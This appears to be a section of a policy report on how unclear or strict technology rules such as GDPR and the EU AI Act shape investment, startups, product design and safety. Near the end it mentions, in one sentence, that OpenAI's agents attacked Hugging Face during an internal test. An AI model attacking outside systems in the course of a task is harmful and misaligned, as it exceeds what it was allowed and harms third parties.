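Stronger enforcement makes the company comply when the rules are cheap to follow and drives it out of the market when they are expensive. If the company cannot tell whether complying will cost 20 or 50, it has a reason to hold the product back until it knows, because the average cost of 35 is more than it would earn. It would comply if it knew the cost was 20.

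According to Lancieri and colleagues, Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. That may well be the reason, but a company that wants lighter rules also benefits from blaming the law for a missing product.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes worldwide. Countries may keep different rules that companies can live with, agree on common ones, follow the strictest large market, or split into separate systems. Apple's switch to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required it is an example of the third. AI services are easier to vary by country than chargers, because a company can check where a user is and switch features off. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to keep their own rules where it matters most to them and cooperate only in selected areas. In the full article, *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri writes that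 groups of countries with similar interests may push for common rules, but that differing interests and high stakes will work against this and push countries toward isolationism.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes an early version of a study by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) of 97,717 venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the money invested fell by 13%. European investors did not cut back significantly. Two of the researchers had outside support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

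The comparison could mislead if American investors were losing interest in Europe for other reasons. A newer version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), therefore also compares industries that handle a lot of personal data with those that do not, since a general loss of interest in Europe would have affected both. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the other industries.

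Some of the investment returned through deals that combined American and European investors. In the early version, these deals became much more common, presumably because a local partner understood the rules. The drop in investment also shrank over time. GDPR did not get any looser in those years, so the recovery suggests that investors had partly been reacting to not knowing what the law would mean in practice. They may also have found enforcement milder than they had feared.

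The evidence on AI startups is weaker. Crunchbase, a database of companies, lists more than 55,000 AI startups founded between 2005 and 2023. After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI startups in the EU fell relative to the United States. The proposal was years from taking effect, so the drop looks like a response to expected costs and uncertainty.

But other things happened in AI after April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the investment that followed went to American companies, so the gap would have widened even if Europe had founded as many startups as before. Crunchbase may also list young European companies later than American ones, and a European founder's company may count as American if it is registered in the United States. Comparing European countries with each other, or high-risk products with low-risk ones,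 would be more convincing.

In healthcare AI, by contrast, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) found no lasting, statistically significant change in approved devices or new patents in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, which used six years of data from before and after the act was announced. Venture funding differed on average between the EU and other countries, but the comparison doesn't explain why. The findings may not apply to other industries, since medical device makers already faced strict rules and the act added relatively little to them. Changes in research also take years to appear in patent data.

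Lighter rules don't always attract investment. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) compares parts of the United States where antitrust officials reduced their enforcement with parts where they did not. Where enforcement was reduced, venture investment fell by about $683,000 a year per startup, or 27% of the average. A plausible reason is that investors see startups as riskier when officials do less to stop dominant companies from abusing their position.

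Abiri uses such evidence to argue that rules and growth are compatible. He also cites a model of AI regulation in five jurisdictions in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers, and strict regulation becomes best for them when foreign competition is intense. That contradicts the usual view that a rival is a reason for fewer rules. But a government worried about losing a race may care more about its companies than about consumers.

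### Why large firms gain

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Even if a company with 5,000 employees paid ten times as much as one with 50, it would pay only a tenth as much per employee. Unclear rules add to the small company's costs because it may have to pay for legal advice to find out which rules apply.

Large companies can also survive a wrong guess. In the example at the start of this section, a firm that invests just before strict rules arrive loses 40. A company worth thousands could easily absorb that loss, but a startup that had raised 100 would be left with 60 and a product it could not sell at a profit.

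*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's model, people in the long run got about a third less value from apps than they would have without the law, not counting whatever the extra privacy was worth to them.

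*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, describes research in which the largest technology companies increased their shares of the advertising and analytics markets while smaller firms found it harder to compete. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies with many European customers lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers had no significant losses. The GDPR is a strict law with some unclear parts, and none of these studies isolates the effects of the unclear parts.

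The most detailed evidence on the AI Act comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a later workshop with 15 participants, including companies and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported it. The interviews can show how firms reason, but 15 are too few to tell how common that reasoning is. Companies also had a motive to complain, because the EU was about to decide whether to delay the rules. Still, most interviewees supported the act's aims, and SAP, the German software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones.

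Some customers now prefer large suppliers because they assume those suppliers comply. Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts, said Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis, while many smaller vendors had major deficits. Customers can also pass the uncertainty on to their suppliers. Tiplu, which makes hospital software, has seen calls for bids that require products to meet all legal requirements that "may apply," now and in the future. A small supplier that signs such a clause takes on a risk it cannot estimate, while a large one can have its lawyers negotiate narrower wording.

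### Redesigning the product

Firms can also change a product so that stricter rules do not apply to it. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2011) distinguishes two kinds of innovation that rules can cause. Narrow rules can lead a company to build something they don't cover, as when a bank responds to regulation of checks by developing electronic transfers. Companies cannot avoid broad rules this way, so they improve their existing products, as carmakers did under emissions limits.

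Companies can avoid Europe's high-risk tier by limiting a product to narrow tasks, which are exempt. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants could remove the ranking and sell a program that only sorts applications by date. If the ranking was the dangerous part, the law has worked as intended. But the maker could also keep the ranking, call it "sorting," and wait to see whether anyone objects. According to Hacker and colleagues, some companies describe their products in ways that reduce their apparent exposure and put off deciding which tier the products belong to. Others avoid high-risk products altogether, even when they lose business by doing so.

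Companies can also build on someone else's model, which costs less upfront and leaves the model's maker to meet the rules for general-purpose models. But if a company trains the model further on its own data (fine-tuning) and uses more than a certain amount of computing to do so, the AI Act treats it as the provider of a new model. BMW pointed out that only the original maker can fulfill some of the resulting duties, such as showing that the model was trained in line with copyright law. This gives companies a reason to limit fine-tuning, even if more would make the product better or safer.

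Open-weight models raise a similar problem. A legal software company told Hacker and colleagues that it could not see how such models had been trained, so it found it extremely hard to show compliance in high-risk uses. Unclear duties thus favor closed models from large companies that can supply the paperwork. But in the experiment on American managers, those who read about regulation planned to spend less on outside AI software. They may have trusted outside products less, or just moved money to strategy first.

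A company can also keep its AI internal. Many rules apply only once a product reaches the market, so a developer that uses a model only for its own research has fewer to follow. There is little good evidence on how often companies do this because of the rules, and it would be hard to collect because the public does not see these models. The interviews instead suggest that companies hesitate even to use AI tools internally when they cannot tell which duties apply.

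### Careful firms hold back, bold ones don't

The evidence so far is mostly about firms becoming more cautious. But an unclear rule affects careful companies more than careless ones, because careful companies ask what the rule requires and wait for an answer before launching.

In interviews published in *Stuck in translation*, people in digital health said that pharmaceutical companies, which have stricter internal checks, held back from digital products because the rules were unclear. That left more of the field to startups, and many innovators launched products without contacting a regulator first. The head of one startup said that other startups had recommended avoiding "regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible." Some interviewees worked for pharmaceutical companies and had a reason to present themselves as the responsible ones, but the startup head's account supports theirs.

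Hacker and colleagues found something similar in AI, where some companies were postponing compliance with the AI Act until there were authorities to enforce it. Empion, a startup that makes hiring software, complained that it was spending money to comply while competitors ignored the law, so that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out." A startup may also have less to lose than an established company. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, and if the product succeeds before anyone enforces the rules, they may be able to pay for compliance later.

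Unclear rules can therefore make the public less safe while reducing the number of products on sale. Suppose 1,000 people use AI health services. Half use careful companies, which harm 1% of their users, and half use careless ones, which harm 5%, so 30 people are harmed in total. If the careful companies withdraw and half of their customers move to the careless ones, the careless companies have 750 users and harm about 38. Total harm rises whenever more than a fifth of the careful companies' customers move to careless ones.

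A clear, strict rule, if enforced, would cost careless companies more than careful ones, which already do most of what it requires. Vague rules with weak enforcement are the worst combination for safety, because they hold back only the companies that try to comply.

### Commercial risk and safety risk

Most of the responses described above lower a company's commercial risk. Whether they also make people safer depends on the response.

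Smaller steps usually make people safer, because regulators and users understand an improved version of an old product better than a new one. But some of the new products that firms give up would have been useful, and a few would have prevented harm. A hospital that postpones an AI system for spotting tumors avoids a lawsuit over the system's mistakes and spares its patients those mistakes, but it also misses tumors that the system would have caught.

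NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps became less intrusive after GDPR, as the law intended. But the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%, so the apps lost were not all worthless. Whether the gain in privacy justifies that loss depends on how much one values privacy, which the studies of apps do not settle.

In the experiment on managers, reading about any of the four kinds of rule made them consider safety more important when adopting AI. They also planned to use less AI. Together, these changes would probably reduce accidents, at least in the short run. But among the ethical concerns, safety rose the most, and none of the texts made managers worry more about jobs that AI might replace. Managers seem to respond more to dangers they can picture and measure, so vague duties about fairness or transparency may change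 less than lawmakers hope.

When a company moves a product to another country, it moves the risk there too, though sometimes only a little of it. Keeping a chatbot out of Europe spares Europeans its mistakes, but if a company moves the development of a dangerous model to a country with lighter rules, Europeans may still face the cyberattacks that the model makes possible.

Keeping a model inside the company protects customers from its faults but also prevents outsiders from finding them. A system that can act on its own poses a safety risk well before it poses a commercial one. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had sold the model.

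The effect is also mixed when most customers choose from a few large suppliers. Large companies can pay for safety teams that startups cannot afford. But if most hospitals rely on the same two or three models, one flaw can affect all of them at once, so each hospital's sensible choice of a safe supplier increases the risk for everyone.

Lighter rules may not make products more dangerous if companies have another reason to be careful. After American regulators loosened the rules for some types of medical device, more companies entered the market and procedures using those devices became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly, and for some types reports of harm fell, possibly because makers worried more about lawsuits. Lawsuits may be a weaker check on some AI products, because a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly ranked last may never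 find out, while a patient with a faulty implant can usually identify the maker and show the injury.
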